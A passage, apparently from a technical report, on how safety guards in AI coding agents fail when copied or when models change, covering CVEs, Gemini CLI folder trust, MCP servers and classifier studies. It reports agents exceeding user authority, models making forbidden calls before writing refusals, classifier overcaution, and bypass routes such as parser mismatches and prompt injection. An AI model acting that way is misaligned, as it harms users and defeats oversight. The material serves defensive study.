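Where the Syntx record has the ordinary word "syntax", the Roo Code record has the product name "Roo Code", which makes no sense there. Somebody apparently replaced "syntax" and all but one use of "Syntx" with "Roo Code". CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-30311* and *CVE-2026-30314*, both about an agent called Ridvay Code, have the same misplaced product name and the same leftover "Syntx".

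The shared wording is therefore good evidence that someone copied the descriptions, but poor evidence that the programs share code. The reporters may have found the same check in all three agents, or they may have reused one text for three separate checks with similar flaws. The Roo Code description also describes a check that overlooks a standard shell feature, but the July record describes one that looks for that feature and misses nested uses. Roo Code's developers could have added the search for that feature after version 3.46.1, the last that Shodan lists as affected, or the copied description may never have been accurate for Roo Code. As of 15 November 2026, OffSeq had recorded no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

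Other records cover agents with similar names or designs. Vulners' *CVE-2026-30312* describes a line-break flaw in DSAI-Cline, of the same class that Roo Code fixed in 2025. If DSAI-Cline descends from Cline, as its name suggests, it shares that origin with Roo Code, and a fix in one would reach the other only if somebody copied it over. NVD's *CVE-2026-30304* (2026) links to an extension whose marketplace address includes "claude-dev-china", and Claude Dev was Cline's original name. The extension may therefore derive from Cline, but the name does not establish which code it contains.

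Vulners' *CVE-2026-30306* (on SakaDev) and *CVE-2026-30310* (on Sixth) describe two other agents that offer the same choice between running all commands automatically and running only those the model judges safe. The records do not show whether the two agents share code.

Kilo Code is a much clearer case because its developers write that they started it as a fork of Roo Code in 2025 and that the two projects share version history. Kilo released a rebuilt extension on 2 April 2026, based on the agent OpenCode, but the older 5.x extension still uses code derived from Roo Code. That older extension may have the four flaws reported after Roo Code's shutdown, depending on when Kilo's developers last took changes from Roo Code and what they have altered since. The same uncertainty applies to ZooCode, another fork. According to Amplifying, Roo Code's maintainers suggest two successors to users,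 ZooCode and Cline. Roo Code's own notice says Cline has adopted much of what the team built, so code or ideas may also have passed back to Cline, the original project.

Users of the forks cannot answer these questions from the Roo Code records, because the records list Roo Code as the affected product. Someone searching for known flaws in Kilo Code or ZooCode would find these records only if they knew the program was derived from Roo Code and searched for that name too.

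## When the same check runs in a different setting

A copied guard can include every upstream fix and still fail because it runs in a setting its author never considered. It can fail if a different program interprets the agent's actions, if a different person or nobody is watching the agent, if a familiar tool name refers to a different tool, or if the agent faces different attackers.

### Two programs read the same text

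A command check reads text, but a different program decides what that text does. The guard's decision and the action's effect come from two separate readings:

> decision = check(*a*)
>
> effect = interpreter(*a*, *E*)

Here *a* is the proposed action and *E* is the environment, as in the definition of validity. A developer who copies the check gets the same first line, but the second depends on the shell, database or program version the new project uses.

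The command `find` is a harmless example. On Linux it searches for files, while the standard Windows program of the same name searches for text inside files. When a Linux allowlist that includes `find` is copied to Windows, it approves a different program from the one its author examined.

Most of the flaws in Roo Code's approval check were of this kind, where the check and the shell parsed commands differently. In a June 2026 survey, ten of eleven open-source agents left the boundary between the check and the shell exposed in at least one configuration.

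The two readings can also differ when the check identifies the right program but doesn't account for everything it can do. In February, the security company Aikido (2026) reported that Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent derived from Gemini CLI, had treated two common text-processing programs as read-only. Both can also write files and start other programs, so Qwen Code could run them without asking for confirmation when it should have. Version 0.8.0 fixed this by looking for patterns of dangerous use. But the new check still relies on the command's text, and macOS and most Linux systems ship different versions of both programs. Anyone who copies the patterns needs to know which version they were written for.

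A command's text is sometimes not enough to determine whether running it is safe. Git, the version control program, can start other programs during routine operations if a repository's settings specify them. The Hacker News reports that in Cursor before version 2.5, a hostile repository could use this feature to run code when the agent carried out an ordinary Git command. The security researcher Assaf Levkovich attributes the flaw to "a feature interaction in Git", not to Cursor's core logic. The feature is much less dangerous when people run Git in repositories they control, but an agent may run the same command in a stranger's repository. A check that examines only the command can't distinguish between these cases.

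### When nobody can answer the prompt

Gemini CLI can ask users whether they trust a folder before it loads the project's settings. The question matters because those settings can add tools and change environment variables, and a malicious project could use them to run code. In a headless run, such as an automated job on GitHub Actions, nobody is there to answer. The program has to stop or pick an answer itself, and Gemini CLI picked yes. In outline, the check was:

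```
def is_trusted(folder):
    if headless():
        return True
    return folder in trusted_folders
```

That answer is reasonable if a developer is running a script on their own project. It is unsafe if the job reviews pull requests from strangers, because the strangers then supply the settings. Google rated the flaw 10, the maximum severity score, in its advisory of 24 April 2026 (GitHub Advisory Database, *Gemini CLI*, 2026).

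The advisory covers a second flaw, in auto-approve mode, which runs tools without asking. In this mode Gemini CLI ignored the details of the user's allowlist, so allowing one harmless shell command allowed them all. The flaw defeated the strict allowlists that Google had recommended for automated jobs that sort issues submitted by the public.

Two months earlier, the Gemini CLI developer galz10 (2026), in *fix(core): improve headless mode detection for flags and query args*, had made Gemini CLI treat more kinds of command as headless, and therefore trust the folder automatically in more cases. The developer wanted to stop trust errors from interrupting commands that were meant to run without questions. Google's automated code reviewer accepted the change and suggested only removing some duplicated code.

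Within a day, the same reviewer examined a copy of the change prepared for a preview release, Gemini CLI's *fix(patch): cherry-pick 08e8eea* (2026). The reviewer called it "a critical security bypass" and warned that malicious settings could now load from any folder. The developers merged the copy on 12 February anyway. A partial correction followed the next day, but the advisory came 71 days after the warning. The flaw predates the February change, since Google lists all earlier versions as affected. The change still shows how easily a weaker guard can pass as a usability fix when a reviewer considers only whether the new mode runs smoothly.

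Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws. Headless runs now require the owner to trust the folder explicitly, and auto-approve mode follows the allowlist. The fixes also broke some existing jobs. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, those that relied on automatic trust stop loading their project settings until the owner updates the jobs, and some that relied on the allowlist being ignored "may fail silently". A user at a keyboard would soon notice a broken agent, but an automated job can go on failing for weeks before anyone checks it.

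Google's GitHub Action installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, so most of its users would have received the fix and any breakage together. Users who had pinned a specific version avoided the breakage but kept the flaws.

Gemini CLI's handling of folder trust changed again after the April repair. The release notes for version 0.41.0, dated 5 May, list enforced folder trust in headless mode. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* records another correction in version 0.64.0, on 14 October, to how headless runs pass on the trust decision. A fork that copied only the April change would lack both later changes.

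### What the forks did

Developers who take code from Gemini CLI can import a weakened guard as easily as a repaired one. On 27 February, a developer pushed the preview-release change to aioncli, iOfficeAI's fork, 15 days after the automated reviewer's warning and eight weeks before the advisory.

Qwen Code seems to have followed Gemini CLI less closely. In late May 2026, the *qwen-code* repository showed a sync with Gemini CLI 0.8.2 from about six months earlier, before the February change. Its developers may have imported individual changes since that sync.

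Whether Qwen Code needed the April repair depends on its owner's settings. According to *Trusted Folders*, the documentation shipped with Qwen Code 0.17.0, the folder check is off by default, which means Qwen Code treats all folders as trusted. An automated job with default settings therefore runs the risk that Google's advisory describes, but because of a documented default rather than a failed check. The documentation does not explain what happens in a headless run when the check is on.

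There is no public sign that Qwen Code adopted the repair, and its release notes for version 0.16.2, published about a month after the advisory, do not mention it. The notes describe other protections for headless runs, including limits on running time and the number of tool calls, but neither limit applies unless the owner sets it. Qwen Code also began printing a warning when someone uses headless mode with auto-approval and no sandbox, which helps only if someone reads the job's output.

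Another change in that release shows how much a guard can depend on a person being present. Qwen Code used to refuse any command that used a shell feature for running one command inside another, even in auto-approve mode. The developers considered this too strict because many legitimate commands use the feature. Qwen Code now shows a warning and lets the user decide, but in auto-approve mode it runs the command and records it in a debugging log. In an automated job, that log entry can help with an investigation, but it doesn't stop the command from running.

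IBM's Bob Shell handles folder trust much as Gemini CLI once did. IBM's *Trusted folders* matches parts of Gemini CLI's documentation almost word for word, which suggests that the texts share an origin but doesn't show that the code does. In a non-interactive session, Bob Shell trusts any folder that has no recorded trust decision. IBM discloses this and tells owners of sensitive systems to record their decisions beforehand. Bob Shell overrides auto-approval if the owner has marked the folder as untrusted.

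| Program | Headless run in a folder with no recorded decision |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 | Trusts the folder |
| Gemini CLI from 0.39.1 | Requires explicit trust |
| Qwen Code 0.17.0, default settings | Trusts the folder, because the check is off |
| Qwen Code 0.17.0, check turned on | Not documented |
| IBM Bob Shell | Trusts the folder |

The entry for the repaired Gemini CLI follows Google's advisory. The program's current documentation, *Trusted Folders*, is less clear. It still describes the feature as off by default, and states that a headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error if the feature is on. The two documents also give different names for the setting that marks a folder as trusted in an automated job. An owner who copies either name should check that the installed version supports it.

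### Approvals tied to a name

Many agents let a user approve a tool once and then remember the decision. The simplest version records the tool's name:

```
if tool.name in approved: run(tool)
```

This check is sound in an agent whose tools are all built in, because each release ships a tool's name and code together. If a developer copies the check into a framework that loads MCP servers, someone else controls the code behind the name and can change it after the user has approved the tool.

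Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often servers change, using the entire public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers in the registry, 8,900 had more than one published version. For each of these, Kraishan compared the description, software packages and network address listed in successive versions.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
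|---|---|---|
| Any advertised change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counted as silent if the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. About 21% of servers in the whole registry changed something, and 17% did so silently. Those shares are low partly because 12,743 servers had only one version and could not show a change.

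Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and even correcting a spelling mistake counted as a change, so 40.6% is not the rate at which approvals become invalid. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more serious, because an approved name now leads to a different machine and the protocol does not notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. A search of the source code of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, a much-discussed form of attack, but it could not detect disguised ones.

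The census could also have missed important changes because the registry does not record tool definitions. A server that offered only searches could add a tool for deleting files without appearing in any of these figures. The share of servers whose tools have changed in ways that matter to an approval could be higher or lower than 40.6%.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry records when a server was published, not when anyone installed it, so Kraishan goes too far in inferring that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has since changed. A user who installs a server months after publication reviews a version that already includes the early corrections.

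Silent changes may still be a useful warning. In Kraishan's scan of source code, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. But only 56% of the findings in a hand-checked sample were genuine. Kraishan also suggests that immature development leads to both frequent changes and weak code, in which case neither has to cause the other.

Kraishan recommends that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host. In the meantime, clients could record the host and a fingerprint of the package along with the name. That would catch the 370 moves and any altered package, but not new code on a remote server that keeps its address, since the client never receives that code.

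### When the description is wrong

Even if nothing has changed since the user's approval, the description they relied on may not match the tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with their descriptions. They counted a tool as consistent if it met two conditions:

> claimed function = actual function
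>
> actual effects ⊆ disclosed effects

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right, so the tool has no effects beyond those in its description. In one of the paper's examples, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the city in the user's history and sends the query to an analytics service. An approval prompt that shows only the description would not show the user these extra effects, and a guard that automatically allows tools described as read-only would also miss them.

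About 1,900 of the tools (9.93%) failed at least one condition, and most of these came from a small fraction of the servers. The most common problem was a description that promised more than the tool could do. That can waste a user's time, but it doesn't give the tool any power the user didn't approve. The share of tools with hidden functions or effects, which matter more to a guard, is therefore smaller than 9.93%.

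A language model made the comparisons. The researchers asked it once whether the description matched the code and once whether there was a mismatch, then had it settle any disagreement between its answers. This reduces errors caused by the wording of the question, but not errors that the model makes both times.

Some of the mismatches may be deliberate, but the researchers also point to ordinary causes, such as developers changing the code and forgetting to update the description. A guard that relies on descriptions can therefore go stale because someone else neglected their documentation, even if neither the guard nor the name it checks has changed.

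### Mistakes and attacks

Suppose a denylist recognises 99% of the destructive commands that a model writes by mistake. If the model makes ten such mistakes a year, the list will miss one about every ten years. An attacker doesn't have to wait for that. In an open-source agent anyone can read the list, look for a form it doesn't cover and try to make the agent use that form. In simplified terms:

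> miss rate for mistakes = share of mistaken commands written in an uncovered form
>
> miss rate for an informed attacker ≈ 1, if any uncovered form exists

The second line assumes that the attacker can get the agent to propose the command, for instance through prompt injection. A model that usually refuses would lower the risk, but it would not make the denylist more effective. Copying a denylist unchanged from a private tool into an agent that reads public web pages moves the denylist from the first line to the second.

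Google now asks owners to consider this before they configure a job. According to Gemini CLI's *trust guidance*, an owner whose automated job handles only trusted data, such as code from the repository's owners, can safely mark the folder as trusted. An owner whose job handles untrusted data has to restrict what the agent can do first, and only then mark the folder as trusted. Both jobs end up with the same line:

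```
GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE: 'true'
```

Suppose a company uses this line in a private repository where only employees can open pull requests. A developer then copies the workflow file into a public repository where anyone can open one. The folder check exists to keep malicious project settings from loading, but in the public repository it accepts whatever settings a stranger submits. The developer can't tell from the copied file that the line was safe only because pull requests were limited to employees.

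Google's examples pose the same risk to developers who copy only part of them. A change titled *Modernize example workflows for trust and security* added a trust setting to every example and replaced unsafe shell tools with narrower ones for listing, reading and searching files. A developer who copies the trust setting but keeps their own shell tools gets the permission without the restrictions that were supposed to come first.

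### Guards that travel well

Some guards depend much less on their surroundings because the program that carries out an action also enforces the limit. In Postgres, for example, an owner can create a database account for the agent and allow it only to read a particular table:

```
GRANT SELECT ON patients TO agent_reader;
```

Postgres both interprets each query and checks the account's rights, so the query can't be interpreted one way for the check and another way when it runs. The account's limits apply whether or not a person is watching, regardless of which tool sent the query or how that tool describes itself. They apply equally to mistakes and attacks. Datadog Security Labs recommended using an account with limited rights for Anthropic's reference server.

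The line still depends on two conditions. The account in the new project must not already own the table, because `GRANT` only adds rights and can't remove the owner's. The agent must also have no other way to log in. Even then, an attacker who controls the agent could read every patient's name, because the line limits only changes. After copying the setup, a developer can test the first condition by attempting a harmless change to the table and confirming that Postgres rejects it.

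Sandboxes enforced by the operating system have a similar advantage, because their limits hold even when a command is parsed incorrectly. However, they are harder to port between operating systems, and they cover only what runs inside them. In the Gemini CLI case, the malicious settings could run commands "before the agent's sandbox even initialized", according to the security company Novee, as quoted by The Hacker News. A developer who copies a sound sandbox into another agent therefore has to check what that agent loads before the sandbox starts.

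## When the model behind the guard changes

An owner who switches an agent to a newer model can change how well its guards work, even if the tools, operating system and guard code stay the same. Sometimes the vendor makes the switch. When Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's rates therefore describe an earlier version of the guard.

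### How guards depend on a model

A fixed check, such as a path comparison, gives the same answer whichever model proposed the action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with and without fixed checks that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. Without added safety instructions, the checks reduced leaks of personal data for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. They had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

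A new model changes which actions reach the check. Yang and colleagues gave three agents the same 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. They recorded 24 actions beyond the user's authority from Claude Code, 35 from Qwen Code and 84 from Codex. These products differ in their software as well as their models, so the model may explain only part of the gap.

Some fixed checks also depend on a model's usual output. Claude Code's deny rules on shell commands, for example, can miss a command if the next model usually writes it in another form, even though nobody has edited the rules.

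A written instruction works only if the model follows it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code gives the model `CLAUDE.md` as context but does not enforce it, so any requirement that must hold belongs in a permission rule.

Replacing either the model that proposes actions or the model that judges them can make a classifier's measured error rates wrong. More users now depend on such a guard because Anthropic has made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

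### Misses and false alarms in 1,000 actions

Even if a classifier's error rates stay the same, its results change with the share of harmful actions it receives. If that share is *p*, then in 1,000 actions

> misses = 1,000 × *p* × miss rate
>
> false alarms = 1,000 × (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

The table uses Anthropic's published miss rate (17%) and false-alarm rate (0.4%) for auto mode. The harmful shares are invented.

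| Harmful actions in 1,000 | Misses | False alarms | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| 100 | 17 | 3.6 | 96% |

If a new model proposes ten times as many harmful actions, ten times as many get through the guard. The user sees about as many false alarms as before, and a larger share of the blocks are correct, so the guard may seem to have improved.

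A safer model has the opposite effect. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, about five in six blocks are mistakes. The owner may conclude that the classifier has become too strict and turn it off, even though its error rates haven't changed and it still stops most of the remaining harmful actions.

### Giving the classifier a stronger model

In practice the error rates change too. Yang and colleagues recorded the requests that three products sent to their classifiers, then sent them to a stronger model from the same vendor. The table shows how many times the models approved actions that went beyond the user's authority.

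| Product | Misses with the usual model | Misses with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77 of 84 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 82 of 84 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Qwen Code | 25 of 35 (Qwen 3.7 Max) | 26 of 35 (Qwen3.8-2.4T) |
| Claude Code | 10 of 24 (Claude Sonnet 5) | 1 of 24 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The stronger models did no better in Codex or Qwen Code. The small increases in missed actions mean little, because a model's decisions vary between runs. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs.

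The apparent improvement in Claude Code came entirely from refusals. Its classifier runs a quick filter, then a second stage that judges flagged actions more carefully. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. As a result, false alarms on 224 legitimate actions from another set of tasks rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%).

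The request format seems to have triggered the refusals, since the researchers also tested Opus 5.5 with one field renamed. A prompt that works well with one model can therefore fail completely with its successor. Here the failure stopped useful work, but in a copy of the guard that treats a missing verdict as approval, the same model change would let those actions through.

The high miss rates in the table exaggerate how badly the classifiers judged. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but did not say to delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. These are best-case results, because the researchers wrote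 the sentences from the benchmark's answer key.

Stating the limits did more than replacing the model, but the choice of model still mattered. In a common test procedure, GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 37% of legitimate actions without the added sentence and 38% with it. When tool outputs and details of the affected objects were added to the original requests, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. A developer who changes a classifier's input to suit one model could therefore make the classifier worse for a project that uses another.

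Some guards use a smaller model trained only to recognise unsafe text. Such a model can fail when a developer moves it from a chatbot to an agent. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe cases in records of agents' actions. The paper presents a competing classifier, but its explanation is plausible: most such models were trained on single prompts or short conversations, and an agent's record is long and full of tool calls.

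A classifier can also become outdated without changing. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that scored only 21.56 on a new kind of political misinformation. Two versions later, after retraining, it scored 98.98, above the 95 required for release. Its scores on general safety benchmarks stayed roughly level throughout, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the original gap.

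Retraining has its own risk. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that newer versions of safety classifiers covered more kinds of harm, but it warned of "risk forgetting" on common categories. Both papers tested text classification, so their scores do not predict how well a classifier would judge shell commands.

### The same safety rule in six models

Cartagena and Teixeira directly tested what happens when a developer gives one model a safety rule written for another. In February 2026 they ran six models as agents in simulated workplaces, including a drug company, a school and a law firm. They prompted the agents to retrieve or export protected data, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules. In some runs, they ended the agent's instructions with a few sentences about safety, which told it to check that each action was authorised, not to access sensitive personal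 data without permission, and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools.

The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call. Each figure comes from about 750 runs and has a margin of error of 2 to 4 points.

| Model | Without the safety wording | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 34 |
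| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 17 |

The wording helped every model, but forbidden attempts still occurred in 5% of runs with Claude and 62% with DeepSeek. A developer who tested it on Claude would have good reason to trust it, but someone who copied it into an agent running DeepSeek would get much weaker protection.

Much of Claude's lead came from not using tools at all. Without the safety wording, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden attempts between 11% and 24% of the time. Claude therefore scored high partly for the same reason that a check that refuses everything would.

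The same instruction can have opposite effects in different models. Another version of the prompt, which encouraged the models to use tools proactively, lowered the share of safe runs for five models but raised DeepSeek's from 21% to 50%, mainly because DeepSeek then made fewer calls of any kind.

The models' replies did not reliably show what they had done. Even with the safety wording, 219 runs ended in a written refusal after the model had already attempted a forbidden call. Anyone who tests a rule on a new model by reading its replies would count these runs as successes.

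The experiment compared models from six vendors, so it does not show how much a rule's effect changes between versions of one model. The figures are also much too pessimistic for ordinary use, where few requests try to make the agent break its rules.

### How well agents follow ordinary instructions

There is more evidence about ordinary instructions than about safety rules. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the same short comment:

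```
// @tracked
```

The instruction is easy to understand, and a program can check whether the agent followed it. No agent added the comment unless the instruction file asked for it. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions with five programming tasks and varied the length of the file, the position of the instruction, the number of files and whether there was a contradictory instruction.

None of these changes had a detectable effect. For example, agents followed the instruction for 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. The model made a larger difference. With the same file and the same version of Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction for 67.7% of functions and Claude Opus 4.6, generally the stronger model, for 54.9%. That result is less certain than the study's thousands of functions might suggest, because functions from one session are not independent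 and each model had only about 50 sessions.

Opus 4.7 complied for 82.0% of functions, but this doesn't show that the newer model was more likely to comply. It needed a newer version of Claude Code, which also turned on a different reasoning mode. McMillan also excluded from the 82.0% the quarter of sessions in which the model replied with a question and wrote no code. Users who upgrade often get a new model and new software together, so they may notice a change in behaviour without knowing what caused it.

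Compliance also fell as sessions went on. The odds that a function carried the comment dropped by an average of 5.6% with each additional function, although the decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test it. If safety rules behave similarly, a short test after a model change would overstate compliance.

The study shows that a model can read a clear rule in a file and still fail to follow it about a third of the time. These percentages should not be used as estimates for safety rules, because leaving out a comment is an easy oversight, while deleting a database takes a deliberate action. Developers also train models specifically to avoid some harmful actions.

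### When the instruction file is out of date

Following a rule too faithfully can also cause trouble. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, one file specified `print` for messages in a project that had moved to a logging library. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each project, and each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions.

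They ran every project twice with each agent, then again after adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs in total. In that sentence, they told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagreed, and to list the disagreements in its final reply.

| | Claude Code (Sonnet 5.5) | Codex (GPT-6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
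| Choices that matched the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that matched the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but usually followed the outdated file. Codex sometimes changed working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. With the extra sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, all tests passed, and both reported conflicts in every run.

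Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to agents receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Vendors train models to give tool output less authority, so that text planted in a file or web page cannot take control of the agent. This defence against prompt injection also makes agents keep following outdated instructions. The effect of the sentence fits this explanation, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without the ranking of instructions above tool output.

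The study covered ordinary conventions, and its remedy could be harmful if applied to safety rules. Suppose an instruction file requires every file tool to call `may_write`, but two older tools wrongly omit the call. An agent following the added sentence would copy those tools when writing a third and leave out the check. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents were more likely to follow a rule over existing code when the rule stated that it took priority, and a safety rule needs that effect.

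Teams fairly often write rules that their code already breaks. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. They found that 33 (18%) were broken on the day they were written, usually by older code, and that nearly all of those stayed broken. Such a rule often describes what the team wants the code to become. By contrast, developers corrected 61% of the descriptions of file locations that had gone out of date.

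Xu and Wu draw a similar distinction between rules and descriptions when they recommend changes to how vendors train models, but their sentence relies on the agent to make that distinction. They did not test a version that exempts security rules. Until someone does, an owner who adopts the sentence could at least add that exemption and use the list of conflicts to find instructions that need review.

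### Rules that outlive their reasons

A model change can make a rule less effective or less necessary, even if the file containing it stays the same. Suppose a developer wrote "Ask before every database change" because an early model often confused the test database with the real one. If the next model follows the rule less reliably, the rule protects less than it did. If the next model no longer confuses the databases, the rule may interrupt useful work for little benefit.

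Developers rarely remove rules that better models have made unnecessary. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with AI code editors, surveyed 99 practitioners, and classified the reasons for 511 rule changes. Only 9 changes (1.8%) were deletions of obsolete or redundant rules, a category that includes rules no longer needed because models had improved. Most of the projects were small and had short histories, so their rules had little time to become obsolete.

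When a model makes a mistake, developers tend to add a rule. Of the 99 respondents, 77 said they changed rules to correct errors, and in 22 of the 32 such corrections found in the repositories, the developer added a new rule instead of changing or deleting an old one. Thirty-eight respondents also said they copied and adapted rules from other projects or templates, so a copied rule may have been written to correct a model that the new project has never used.

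*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the longer an instruction had been there, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti suggests that people forget why they wrote a rule and then don't dare remove it. Developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which supports this explanation.

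Only 0.9% of the instructions included the reasoning behind them. Zarzycki's census found some reason for about a quarter of directives, probably because it used a broader definition.

About two-thirds of the lost instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, single commits that deleted at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. Such a rewrite clears out obsolete rules, but it can also delete a safety rule without anyone considering that rule on its own.

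A change of model can also affect how fast rules accumulate, because agents often maintain these files. In one of Chakrabarti's experiments, models revised a set of instructions over 15 rounds, with feedback on which hidden requirements their text had failed to meet. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference set, Claude Sonnet 5 with 3.1 times and Claude Opus 5 with 6.7 times. The requirements concerned the form of written answers, such as the number of paragraphs, so the result may not apply to safety rules.

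It is less clear whether unnecessary rules weaken the useful ones. Chakrabarti reports that pruning real instruction files improved compliance by 17.7% in a small test, whereas McMillan found that file length had no effect. McMillan tracked one simple instruction among other text, while Chakrabarti measured compliance with many requirements, which gives instructions more opportunity to interfere with one another.

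Accumulated rules can also contradict each other. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined instruction files from 100 popular projects. A language model flagged contradictions in 28 of them, and a researcher confirmed 16. One file named two different folders for the same kind of component. Another 24 files had not changed since they were created, although work on all those projects had continued.

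The researchers quote Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. McMillan's experiment suggests that the choice isn't always arbitrary, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the required comment about equally often with and without a contradictory instruction (64.1% and 63.7%). But this result comes from a single pair of instructions. If one line in a file permits an action and another forbids it, a new model could follow a different line from the old one.

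Security rules changed less than most others in the projects that Cai and colleagues studied, and 61.9% of the changes were deletions. The percentages imply 13 deletions among 21 changes, out of 290 rules, so the pattern rests on very few cases. Most of these rules probably cover the code an agent writes, such as how to build database queries safely, rather than what the agent may do. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers delete vague security rules because such rules make models overcautious, and rely on automated code analysis instead. If so, some deletions replaced a written rule with a check that does not depend on a model, but the study did not establish how many.

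## How copies can be found

A pasted guard often has no record of its source, so maintainers looking for copies of their guards have to search the code itself. Clone detectors differ mainly in how much a copy can change before they no longer detect it. Guards are harder to find than most code because they are short, and a fix may change only a few characters.

### From whole files to tokens

Comparing file hashes takes the least computation, but it misses any copy in which even one character has changed. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a library of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load. It reports 41 copies of one skill in 35 repositories, all with the same text but different headers. Because the headers differed, every file had a different hash, and comparing whole files did not match any of them. Hashing the text without the header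 would have matched all 41.

To find renamed copies, a program splits the code into tokens (names, brackets, operators and so on) and replaces each name with a placeholder. The exact and renamed versions of the path check that illustrated the clone types then become identical:

```
def NAME(NAME):
    NAME = NAME(NAME)
    return NAME.NAME(TEXT)
```

A search for guards should keep constants such as `"/work/"`, which the program has also replaced here.

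Edited copies need a score instead of a yes or no. A common choice is Jaccard similarity, applied to short sequences of tokens instead of single words. Take two path checks in JavaScript:

```
allowed = normalize(path).startsWith("/work/");
allowed = !normalize(path).startsWith("/work/");
```

The upper line has 12 tokens, which make 10 sequences of three neighbouring tokens, such as `allowed = normalize`. The lower line has one more token, the `!`, and 11 sequences. No sequence repeats within a line, and the lines share eight:

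> J = 8 / (10 + 11 − 8) = 8/13 ≈ 0.62

A program reports this pair if its threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7. A lower threshold finds more edited copies but also more unrelated code. The `!` means "not", so despite the similarity, the lower line blocks the permitted folder and allows everything else.

In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 7,508 repositories listed as MCP servers to find out how often a high similarity score means real cloning. By hand, they confirmed as clones 60% of the pairs with high Jaccard similarity and 85% of the pairs with high scores on ssdeep, a "fuzzy" hash that changes only slightly when a file does. Both figures are rough because they come from a sample of 100 pairs that included both high and low scores. Some of the false matches probably occurred because many of these servers do similar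 jobs and need similar code for logins, requests and errors. The study compared whole repositories and did not examine guards separately.

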